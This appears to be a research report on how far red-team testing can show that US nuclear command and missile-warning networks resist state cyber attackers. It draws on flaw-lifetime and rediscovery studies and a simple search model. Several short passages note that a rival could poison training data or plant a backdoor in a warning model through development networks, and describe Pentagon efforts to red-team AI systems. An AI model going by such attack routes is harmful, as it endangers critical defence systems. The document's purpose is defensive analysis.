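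DOT&E reported in fiscal 2019 that longer, persistent operations had found a number of critical vulnerabilities that earlier tests had missed, which led to repairs. In later reports, the office described the extra findings as subtler and more pervasive. It has not published their number, their severity or when in an operation the teams found them. Part of the improvement may have come from using several teams or more skilled operators, since the persistent operations differed from ordinary tests in more than their length.

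If increasing the testing time about 13-fold, from two weeks to six months, still revealed new critical flaws, an owner has no good reason to assume that a further 20-fold increase, to ten years, would reveal none. To estimate when new findings might stop, testers would need to publish, or at least keep, a record of them over time. A steady fall in new findings per month would be encouraging, though it could also mean that the team had run out of ideas.

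The slow pace of a persistent operation also changes what a test reveals about defenders. A team with one week has to scan quickly, which makes it easier to notice. Catching that team shows that defenders can detect a hurried attacker, but a state with years available can spread the same activity over months.

### What a red team's failure proves

Military defences have improved in some places. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E found that at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or could not move around inside even when the commands gave them access. The second result is more impressive because it covers an attacker who has already got past the outer defences, perhaps with a stolen password. Elsewhere red teams still routinely broke through the perimeter.

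A year later most of the commands and services that the office assessed had effective outer defences, and defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its objectives. Red teams that got inside still generally succeeded, and DOT&E thought a persistent adversary was "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". In fiscal 2025 Navy ships reported more of the incidents that red teams caused. The office attributed this to a specialist defence team on board and to planned responses that the defenders had circulated before each assessment, preparation that might not be in place before a real attack.

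If a moderate-level team attacks a network and fails, the network may be able to resist every attacker, or it may resist moderate attackers but not advanced ones. The team would fail in both cases, so the owner cannot tell from the failure which is true.

An example with invented figures shows how much the owner learns. Before the test, the owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the network would resist an advanced attacker, a 30 per cent chance that it would resist only moderate and weaker attackers, and a 60 per cent chance that a moderate attacker could get in. Even if a moderate attacker could get in, a red team has a 20 per cent chance of failing through bad luck or lack of time. The total probability that the red team will fail is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 + (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.52.

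After a failed attack, the chance that the network can resist a moderate attacker rises from 40 per cent to 0.40 / 0.52, or about 77 per cent, but the chance that it can resist an advanced attacker rises only from 10 per cent to 0.10 / 0.52, or about 19 per cent. The owner can be much more confident about moderate attackers, but an advanced one would still probably succeed. The chance of resisting an advanced attacker rises only because the network is now less likely to be in the weakest group. More tests by moderate teams could raise that chance to 25 per cent at most, because a network that resists only moderate attackers will pass every time.

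The real tests could be more informative than this example for two reasons. Specialists sometimes reinforce the red teams, so a particular test may exceed the level of the teams' usual work. The access that commands gave the teams in fiscal 2022 may also have made up for skills or time they lacked. But a command that repairs what one team found will do better when a similar team returns with similar methods. Although the repairs are useful, the better score partly reflects familiarity with the test.

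These results support a modest lower bound on *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack. They make it less likely that a moderate attacker could break into the best-defended headquarters in a few weeks. They do not show that *C* exceeds *B*, the budget of a nuclear-armed state, and the two commands' results cannot be applied to a warning model that no red team has attacked.

### The 2025 cuts to the test office

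On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an order to reduce the Pentagon's independent test office. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he said the cut would save $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed delivery of the best weapons to the forces. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up delivery but feared the loss of independent oversight.

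The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The order left it with 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, based on the sum of the figures for each part of the office in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). That breakdown covers only 89 of the 126 posts that existed before the cuts, so comparisons between parts of the office may be incomplete.

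| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |

The work of these two parts seems most relevant to a warning model, and both recovered more than the office as a whole. The figures count authorised civilian posts and do not show whether the new staff had the experience of those who left. They also exclude military staff and the red teams. The cuts reduced the staff who plan and oversee tests and judge whether the results are good enough, but did not directly remove the people who carry out attacks, because the red teams belong to other organisations.

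GAO found in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing, although they had also streamlined some processes. The officials overseeing individual programmes told the auditors they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Less secure office space made classified work harder. The order also disrupted a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff lost access to those data for about two months, which would have made it hard to compare new results with earlier ones.

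The auditors relied heavily on what the remaining staff told them about the effects on oversight. Those staff were well placed to see the problems, but they had an interest in getting colleagues and resources back. Their warning that more weapons would reach the forces with undocumented shortfalls is a plausible forecast. GAO's published summary includes no count of flaws that testers missed because of the cuts.

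Some new weapons may avoid the office's oversight. The Pentagon buys some through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which officials told GAO the services could use to avoid certain tests. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026) cites GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. A machine-learning component bought this way could enter service without the office reviewing its test plan.

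### How many programmes the office oversees

Accounts differ on whether the office oversaw 173 programmes before or after the removals that followed Hegseth's order. Breaking Defense reported that it was overseeing 173 in May 2025 and removed 90 after the order, which would have left about 83. GAO gives 265 programmes for fiscal 2024 and 173 for fiscal 2025, which would make 173 the number after the removals.

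The office's own list, dated 30 September 2025, four months after the order, supports GAO's version. It has about 170 entries, and the difference from 173 could come from classified programmes or from the way GAO counted related projects. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog organisation, reported a third set of figures, a fall from 251 programmes to 152, perhaps because it used an earlier version of the list. In all three accounts, the office stopped overseeing between 90 and 100 programmes.

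Programmes were removed for reasons that included cancellation, mergers with other programmes and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, so a shorter list does not always mean less testing of the same weapons. The September list still included the next generation of missile-warning satellites and the ground system that will process their data.

In section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argued in August 2026 that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement, and wrote that, as of May, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. The office was studying its staff and workload when GAO published its findings.

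### The removal of public test reports

The office's work is now harder for outsiders to follow. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress had demanded an explanation. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. Federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report if the main one is classified or restricted. Warren and Norcross asked when the office would restore the old reports and resume publication.

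Even unclassified reports can help an adversary, for example by showing that red teams have little practice with a certain kind of attack. But the removed reports had been public for years. POGO found that anyone who knew the address could still open the files on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, and POGO has also published its own copies. A rival's intelligence service probably downloaded the reports long ago, so removing the links is more likely to inconvenience researchers and journalists.

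## Cyber tests of nuclear command networks and missile-warning systems

Between 2019 and 2025, American testers examined nuclear command networks and several missile-warning sensors for cyber weaknesses. The Pentagon's test office has described this work briefly in its annual reports and kept the results classified. The reports show which systems were tested and what hindered the testing, but very little about how well the systems performed.

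### Assessments of NC3, 2019 to 2025

DOT&E took part in classified cyber assessments of NC3 throughout fiscal 2019 at the request of Strategic Command, the Pentagon's chief information officer and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. The assessments were meant to establish the state of NC3's defences and identify ways to improve them, according to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for that year. The office's own team of advanced specialists supported the work. The Pentagon's most senior leaders received the results, and the office reported that attention to the subject increased significantly afterwards. This suggests that the findings were worrying, although leaders might also respond strongly to modest findings about a system this important.

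By fiscal 2022 Strategic Command had ordered the organisations that run NC3 systems to harden them, meaning to close off ways for an attacker to get in. DOT&E met with 20 of these organisations to discuss how they had carried out the order. It reported on their difficulties, advised Strategic Command on later rounds of hardening, and concluded that the effort had produced many important improvements.

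The office described meetings and observations but did not report any red team attacking the 20 organisations' systems after they had made the changes. An organisation can install a safeguard that is still easy to defeat, as GAO found with other weapons. The office calls its method for checking repairs "find-fix-verify". Testers find a flaw, help the owner repair it, and return later to see whether the same attack still works. If it doesn't, that is good evidence that the repair stops that attack, but little evidence that the system can withstand attacks the first team did not think of.

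In fiscal 2025 DOT&E assessed NC3 "sensing and monitoring capabilities" and other parts of NC3 that it did not name. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also describes measurable improvements in Strategic Command's cyber defences during Global Thunder 2025, a nuclear exercise. Defenders had got better at combining data from sensors on several separate NC3 networks to judge whether a mission was safe. These sensors detect intruders on computer networks, not missiles. Better monitoring makes a long stay inside a network riskier for a rival, so it could raise *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack. DOT&E did not publish the size of the improvement.

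### Three obstacles to testing NC3

DOT&E named the same obstacles in fiscal 2022 and 2023: NC3 organisations lacked the capacity to operate and test at the same time, their systems were a complex mix of old and new, and modernisation was still under way.

A shortage of spare equipment and staff limits what red teams may do to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and for how long. The owner of an ordinary system can disconnect it for a week or move its users to a spare. An NC3 organisation without spare equipment or staff has to keep its system running, so a red team must either avoid attacks that could disrupt live operations or wait. The most critical equipment may therefore get the mildest tests, even though a rival planning a single attack during a crisis would have no reason to hold back.

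In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older NC3 systems, which it expected would let red teams try attacks that would be difficult on the working networks. Once DOT&E had validated the copy, engineers could also use it to test new defences and decide where to put sensors. Several teams could attack it for years without disrupting the working networks, which would come closer to the time a rival state could spend than any test on a live network. But the copy leaves out some of the older systems, and software may not reproduce the hardware faults or radio links of those it includes. Validating it also requires comparing it with the real systems, to which access is limited.

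The mix of old and new systems makes it harder to draw conclusions about the whole from tests of its parts. A flaw may lie in the connection between two systems, such as a new program that accepts any message from an old one without checking it. A team that tests each system separately could miss it. With 200 systems there are 19,900 possible pairs. Most pairs probably exchange no data, but even a few hundred connections would be too many for a small team to examine thoroughly in three weeks. Old equipment can also hinder attackers, since they may need to obtain or copy rare hardware before they can practise, but a state with ten years could do that.

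Modernisation makes test results go out of date sooner. If engineers replace a component six months after a test, the old findings may no longer apply, and the new component may have flaws that nobody has looked for. The replacement could also ruin an attack that a rival had spent years preparing, but it would be much less of a setback for a rival with access to the networks where engineers build the new components, because that rival could insert an attack into the next upgrade.

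### The networks where missile defences are developed

In fiscal 2022, the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops American missile defences, was continuing a persistent cyber operation, a long test of two of its networks, one classified and one unclassified. It aimed to find possible flaws and ways to fix them.

DOT&E stated that these were not the missile defence system's operational networks, but called them "paramount" to its development. A red team that tested only these networks could learn whether an intruder might steal designs or alter software before delivery, but not whether an intruder could disrupt the finished system during an attack. For a rival targeting a warning model, access to a development network might be more valuable than access to an operational one, because the rival could tamper with training data or plant a backdoor there.

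The office recommended that the agency continue the operation in fiscal 2023 and committed to ensuring it met the same standards as other persistent operations. The agency is not on the office's list of persistent operations for fiscal 2025. DOT&E has not published what the red team found or how long it stayed.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Space Force's Implementation of Software Assurance* (2024) aimed to determine whether the programme office for the next generation of missile-warning satellites was managing software assurance effectively. It defined software assurance as the level of confidence that software does only what its designers intended and has no vulnerabilities, including any inserted on purpose. The definition covers backdoors, but an audit of this kind examines how an office looks for flaws and does not replace a red team's attempt to exploit them.

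### Warning radars and the missile defence system

American missile defences use many of the same sensors as missile warning. A command network called C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications) connects the sensors to the weapons. The chapter *Missile Defense System (MDS)* in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report lists four recent tests relevant to warning or tracking.

| Date | System | Test | Did DOT&E observe? |
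|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Long Range Discrimination Radar and C2BMC | Cooperative and adversarial cyber tests | Yes |
| April to May 2025 | Early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska | Simulated operational test after an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification | No |
| July 2025 | AN/TPY-2 radar | Cooperative and adversarial cyber tests on an operational radar | No |
| July 2025 | Early-warning radar at RAF Fylingdales, England | Cooperative cyber test | No |

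These four tests are the closest public examples of what a warning model would need. The AN/TPY-2 test is especially relevant because the testers worked on a radar in operational use, which avoids doubts about whether a copy matches the real system. At Fylingdales, the testers acted as insiders, who have authorised access, and near-siders, who have physical proximity. The published description does not mention remote attackers. DOT&E gave no results or durations for any of the four tests.

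The upgrade at Clear involved classifying objects that a radar has detected, a task that a warning model might perform. DOT&E did not state whether the software uses machine learning. A simulation lets testers present far more missiles than anyone could afford to launch, but the result depends on how well the simulated missiles match real ones. DOT&E warned that adversaries were developing missiles faster than the Pentagon was developing targets and models to represent them. A classifier could therefore do well in the simulation but misjudge a new missile, even if nobody had attacked the software.

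DOT&E listed cyber attack among the five main challenges for the missile defence system, as it had the year before. The system has "an extensive cyber-attack surface", which testers had not rigorously examined as a whole in realistic conditions. MDA had struggled to keep such tests as broad as it had planned. Other tests ran late, some components were unavailable, and MDA decided that other components could not be tested as currently configured.

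Tests of separate components cannot fully make up for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs to break into only one of five components, and each has a 90 per cent chance of resisting. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five resist is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the components may share flaws or defences. Only a test with several components and real operators can show whether false data from one radar would mislead the command network, or whether a second sensor would expose it. DOT&E recommended making such tests routine.

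### A mobile ground station for warning satellites

In December 2024 the Space Force finished the initial operational test of a mobile ground station for missile warning, the Space-Based Infrared System Survivable Endurable Evolution (S2E2). The station processes data from the main American warning satellites and from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and it is meant to keep warning available under attack. It replaces a station that Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, traced back to the 1960s.

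DOT&E approved the test plan in October 2024, observed the test and reported that the Space Force had followed the plan. DOT&E completed a classified report in March 2025. The Space Force accepted the station for operations on 25 April, and DOT&E ended its oversight of the station in July.

The public account does not show whether the cyber testing was adequate, or even whether a red team attacked the station. DOT&E classified its whole assessment of the station's effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Its only public recommendation was that the Space Force address all the recommendations in the classified report. The testers evidently found something to improve, but it could be as minor as an unclear training manual or as serious as a major flaw in the station.

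The office was more open about other space systems in the same report. It gave the months of a weather satellite's cooperative and adversarial cyber tests. It also disclosed shortcomings in the draft plan for an adversarial test of Space C2, software for tracking objects in orbit and commanding space defences. It reported that the programme went ahead with an assessment without submitting a revised plan for approval. The office may have said less about S2E2 because nuclear warning is sensitive, so the difference is weak evidence of either a good result or a bad one.

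In fiscal 2025 DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 other systems and judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main cause of the failures. The limitations the office reported that year included networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers. The 12 systems are too few, and too different from a satellite ground station, to estimate S2E2's probability of passing, but they show that a system can reach operational testing and still be vulnerable to cyber attack.

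### Preparing red teams to attack AI

In fiscal 2022, DOT&E started a working group on AI that brought together red teams, national laboratories, universities and federally funded research centres. Its members began to identify methods of attack, performance measures suited to AI and the features a practice range would need. The next year, the office arranged for a permanent environment on an existing military cyber range where testers could assess AI, and developed new cyber attacks against machine-learning systems.

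In October 2024 the office took part in an event at a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, that paired AI-enabled attackers with AI-enabled defenders. The working group met three times in fiscal 2025 to review the methods and tools that red teams still needed. Indo-Pacific Command and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, were among the organisations that wanted help assessing AI in fiscal 2026.

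In December 2024 the Pentagon also issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which sets rules for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Even if the rules require testers to consider attacks on a model, the Pentagon still needs people who know how to carry them out. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E wrote that it needed staff with expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI systems. It also planned to overhaul its testing policies and manuals to support faster weapons purchases, so the rules may change.

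The Senate Armed Services Committee asked DOT&E for a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. DOT&E listed the report as complete in fiscal 2025 but gave only its title and status, so the listing doesn't show how any model performed.

DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build an exemplary AI red team for the Pentagon. The team would combine direct attacks on a model with physical deception, ordinary cyber attacks and electronic warfare, such as jamming. This combination would suit tests of a missile-warning model, which a rival might attack through false heat sources, a contractor's network or a radio link. But SABER was designed around battlefield AI, where testers can drive a vehicle past a camera and record how the model classifies it, and they have no comparable way to rehearse a nuclear attack.

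DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, which covers the period up to September 2025, describes no red-team attack on a machine-learning model used for missile warning. It lists one AI assessment among that year's events but gives no details. A classified test may have taken place then or in 2026. According to the public record, the Pentagon has spent several years preparing to red-team AI systems but has published almost nothing about the results.

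### Testing as a condition for AI in NC3

American officials generally accept AI in NC3 on the condition that people stay in control. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to extend this promise beyond the launch order to warning. General Cotton took a similar position before Congress in 2025.

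The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave testing a larger role. Its *Final Report* (2021) recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission also judged that AI-enabled weapons in general could be used lawfully if they were "properly designed and tested" and a human authorised their use. It wanted dedicated red teams to try to break AI systems, and suggested that agencies share them because experts were scarce. On this view, testers find as many flaws as they can, engineers repair them, and a responsible person guards against any that remain.

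The computer scientist David Parnas argued in a related case that testing could not justify this kind of trust. In 1985 he resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. The designers would not know what weapons and decoys the enemy would send, and a battle would be over too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. He thought large programs become reliable after real use has exposed their errors. Even if the shield would have worked, he argued, its owners would have had no good reason to believe it would. He did not think the AI techniques of the time would solve the problem.

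Other members of the panel replied that engineers could build the shield from loosely connected parts, so that testing a few parts would show how the whole would behave. That answer is less convincing for a single model that takes input from several kinds of sensor, because it has no loosely connected parts to test separately.

Missile warning is easier to test than Parnas's shield in one respect, because warning satellites regularly detect real rockets, including space launches and missile tests. Testers could build up a long record of a model's performance on these ordinary launches. That record would not include a large nuclear attack or a rival's best attempt at deception, so Parnas's objection still applies to those cases.

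Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued more generally in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that testing can make failures of complex autonomous systems less likely but cannot eliminate them, particularly when an adversary is trying to cause them. He therefore gave great weight to the damage a system could do before a person intervened. By that standard, a model that advises an analyst is much safer than one that can act alone.

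Both sides want testing, but they disagree mainly over whether a person can catch the errors that tests miss. An officer with enough time can check a false alarm against another sensor, but may see nothing to question when the model has discarded a real track. Testers could measure how often crews notice errors by feeding them wrong outputs during an exercise, though the crews would have to be unaware of the test. Some tests may not take place, because the board that the Pentagon created in January 2026 can waive any that the law does not require.

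## How long states search in secret, and how rarely two searchers find the same flaw

State intruders have stayed inside networks for years before anyone noticed them. That much time gains a rival less if the owner's testers have already found and repaired the same flaws. Studies of secret software flaws suggest that two searchers often find different ones, and a simple model can use this finding to give rough estimates for a three-week test and a ten-year search.

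### How long state intruders have stayed hidden

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to the network-management software that SolarWinds sells to companies and governments. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its first alert, in December 2020, dated the intrusions to at least March of that year, and SolarWinds traced the intruders' access to its own network back to at least September 2019. They had been inside the company for about 15 months, and inside some of its customers for about nine, before one of the victims, a security firm, exposed them.

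Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, stayed longer. CISA (2024), the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, released the advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* on 7 February with the NSA, the FBI and other American and foreign agencies. According to the advisory, the American agencies had recently seen signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group studied each organisation closely before breaking in and kept studying it afterwards, which matches the Pentagon's description of an advanced adversary.

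In August 2025, American and allied agencies reported that a separate Chinese campaign, much of it against telecommunications companies, dated back to at least 2021, though that is the age of the campaign, not the time spent in any one network. In December, American and Canadian agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had stayed in one victim's network from April 2024 until at least early September 2025, about 17 months.

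Five years is 87 times as long as a three-week test, and ten times as long as the persistent cyber operation that Pentagon red teams ran in fiscal 2023. It is not a typical figure, because agencies publish the cases they consider serious and leave out the many intrusions that defenders catch within days. Nobody can count the intruders who have never been caught. The known cases come mostly from civilian networks, and a rival might not stay undetected as long on a well-guarded military one.

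A state that has stolen a program, or bought the same commercial product, can search it for flaws on its own computers for as long as it likes, and the owner's defenders cannot detect that work. Better monitoring can shorten an intruder's time inside a network, but it does not shorten this search.

### How long secret flaws last

A flaw is useful to a rival only while it stays secret and unrepaired. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, measured how long flaws tend to stay that way. It used records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of secret, unrepaired flaws. The records came from a private group that Ablon and Bogart called BUSBY. They thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

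By March 2016, about 38 per cent of the flaws were still unknown to the public and 40 per cent had become known. The rest either had an uncertain status or had disappeared from newer versions of the software when programmers rewrote the code, apparently without realising they were removing a security flaw.

Ablon and Bogart were able to use survival analysis on 127 of the exploits to estimate how long the flaws stayed secret. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the chance of surviving each successive period from the cases still under observation. Averaging the ages at which flaws became public would have given too short a lifetime, because it would have ignored the flaws that were still secret.

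The exploits had a median lifetime of 5.07 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted at least 9.53 years. The mean was 6.9 years, with a likely range of 5.4 to 8.8, but this estimate depends on extending the survival curve beyond the period Ablon and Bogart could observe. On these figures, a rival who found a flaw at the start of a ten-year programme would have slightly less than a one-in-four chance of still being able to use it at the end.

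But the rival could keep finding new flaws instead of relying on one old one. BUSBY's developers typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and finished 71 per cent of their exploits within a month. A state could therefore lose most of its early discoveries and still have recent ones ready when it wanted to attack.

Ablon and Bogart also looked at whether features such as the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public predicted how long a flaw lasted. None made a statistically significant difference. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a real difference, but the result gives testers no obvious category of long-lived flaw to search for first.

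*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, covers 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022. Most came from Google's list of zero-days that attackers had used. It is usually unknown when a flaw first entered a program, so the researchers measured its lifespan from the last major release before its discovery to the release of the patch. Average lifespans were longest, at about three years, for business computing infrastructure and home equipment such as routers.

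These lifetimes are shorter than BUSBY's, but the study included only flaws that someone had discovered and repaired, so it would have missed the best-kept secrets. Many of the flaws it did include may have been older than the last major release. Tierney and colleagues also estimated that the Marine Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. A nuclear-armed state could afford a programme of that size.

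Both studies concern widely used commercial products. A warning system may include such products, but its specialised software does not attract many independent researchers seeking rewards. If only the owner's testers look for flaws, a flaw could last longer than it would in a web browser. But the rival would have to steal the software before searching it, and a major upgrade might remove a flaw by accident.

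Tierney and colleagues found that minor updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. If warning systems are updated more like industrial equipment than like phones, their flaws will be fixed by accident less often.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery means that a second searcher independently finds a flaw that the first already holds. If it were common, a good red team would remove much of a rival's secret stock without seeing it. The estimates below come from Ablon and Bogart and from *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), which studied flaws reported to software developers.

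| Study and software | Flaws | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart: BUSBY's private stock, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.8% in a year (median) |
| Herr and colleagues: Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues: Firefox browser, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues: Android phone software, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues: OpenSSL encryption library, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

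Herr and colleagues included only the more serious flaws. Across all four products, 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7 per cent, had at least two independent discoverers. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The RAND figure depends heavily on the length of the period. The median share was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. The yearly figure also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. It should not be treated as a fixed rate, because a steady loss of 5.8 per cent a year would give flaws an average life of about 17 years, compared with 6.9 years in the same study.

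The two studies disagree partly because they measured different events. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when any two parties reported the same flaw to its developer. Ablon and Bogart counted one when the public discovered a flaw that BUSBY was keeping secret. People who report flaws often use similar automated tools and look in the same places, whereas a group that wants to keep its flaws secret may look elsewhere and use different methods. The studies also covered different software. All of Herr and colleagues' data came from open-source projects, while about 60 per cent of BUSBY's flaws were in closed systems, mainly Microsoft's.

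Both datasets have weaknesses. BUSBY's is small and remains secret, so outsiders cannot check it. Herr and colleagues published theirs and corrected it in response to reviewers' comments. In the first version, some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicate reports from Google's testing software or from one person. Removing errors of this kind lowered the Firefox rediscovery rate from 17.1 to 14 per cent.

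The corrected rates may still be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a repair is public, and developers do not always record the second report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credited only one of them. Other errors push the rates up, such as counting discoveries as independent when one researcher was following another's work.

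Neither study measured the useful figure for a warning system, which is the chance that the owner's red team finds a flaw that a rival is keeping secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a set of slides on the RAND research, Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been ideal. A military red team probably resembles a rival's experts more closely than the public does, so the overlap could be higher than the one found for BUSBY. But a rival that knows how American red teams work could deliberately search where they do not.

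If the higher estimates are right and apply afresh each year, a flaw with a 12.7 per cent annual chance of rediscovery has a 26 per cent chance of going ten years without being rediscovered (0.873^10 ≈ 0.26). At Android's 21.9 per cent, the chance falls to 8 per cent. A rival that held ten flaws at that rate would still have a 59 per cent chance of keeping at least one for ten years, if rediscoveries were independent. Assuming a constant rate probably understates the rival's chances, because most of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came early.

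Because flaws last a long time and are rarely rediscovered, governments also have a reason to keep them secret. The United States has an official process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the developer or keep it for intelligence work. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, that process would seldom lead to disclosure of flaws held by the NSA. A rival government has the same incentive to stockpile them.

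### Why a larger team can still miss the attacker's flaw

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that a defender who tests far more than an attacker may still be unlikely to find the same flaw. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while the defender has the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours of testing a year.

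Paddy should find about one bug in a year, because he searches for 1,000 hours and each of the million bugs has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up in any hour. Brian searches for 10,000 times as many hours and should find about 10,000 bugs. But that is only 1 per cent of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also about 1 per cent.

Anderson's paper gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would require Brian to have 100 million hours a year. The correct figures strengthen Anderson's argument. After ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has less than a 10 per cent chance of having found any given one. Brian would need about 300 years to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. Even with 100 million hours a year, he would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding all ten within a decade.

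The result follows because there are many bugs and each is hard to find. Paddy can use any bug, but Brian has to find the same one to stop him. Anderson considered three ways in which a defender might escape this problem. If only 1 per cent of bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers to find one in a year, which is still far fewer people than Brian has. One repair, such as a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program), might remove a whole class of bugs. Or engineers might make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs.

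A small core is the most promising of these for a warning system, because the system's owner can choose to build one. Anderson doubted that makers of commercial software would, since strict security makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. A military buyer can insist on a small core, although a large machine-learning model is hard to reduce to a small program that people can check.

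### A model of the search

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, but Anderson's model treats them all as equally hard. A slightly more general model gives each flaw its own rate *r*, the rate at which a team finds it per team-week (one team working for one week). If *r* stays constant, the chance of missing the flaw shrinks by the same proportion each team-week. After *t* team-weeks, that chance is e^(−*rt*), and the chance of having found the flaw is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding the chances of finding each flaw gives the number of flaws a team should expect to find.

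Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has 270 flaws. Twenty are easy to find, with a discovery rate of 0.5 per team-week, so a team takes two weeks on average to find any given one. Fifty are medium, with a rate of 0.02, or about a year each. The other 200 are hard, with a rate of 0.0005, or about 38 years each.

A red team that tests for three team-weeks should find 15.5 easy flaws, 2.9 medium ones and 0.3 hard ones, about 19 in total. The owner repairs them all. A rival then has five teams search the repaired system for ten years, or 2,600 team-weeks. They find all the remaining easy and medium flaws and about 73 per cent of the hard ones, roughly 197 flaws in total.

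The table shows what happens if the owner pays for more testing before the rival starts.

| Owner's testing (team-weeks) | Flaws found and repaired | Flaws the rival then finds | Rival's team-weeks to its first flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 197 | 0.3 |
| 52 | 57 | 159 | 2.2 |
| 260 | 94 | 128 | 11 |
| 2,600 | 215 | 40 | 37 |

Extending the test from three team-weeks to a full year reduces the rival's total by only about a fifth, because nearly all the hard flaws remain. It has a larger effect on *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack. With the easy flaws gone, the rival has to do about seven times as much work to find its first flaw. If the rival needs only one flaw, this effect matters more, and it is a good reason for the owner to test for longer than three weeks.

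But *C* never comes close to *B*, the rival's budget. Even when the owner tests as much as the rival searches, the rival finds its first flaw after about 37 team-weeks, or 1.4 per cent of its budget. On average, the rival finds as many flaws as the testers would have found in another 2,600 team-weeks. So if the owner's red team was still finding flaws when it stopped, a rival with more time will probably find some too.

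### What would change the result

The model assumes that both sides have the same skill and search independently, that every flaw is useful to an attacker, that every repair works and that nobody adds new flaws. Some flaws would not help an attacker, which makes 197 too high. Failed repairs and flaws in new code would make it too low. The rival would also have to spend part of its time obtaining the software and learning how the system works.

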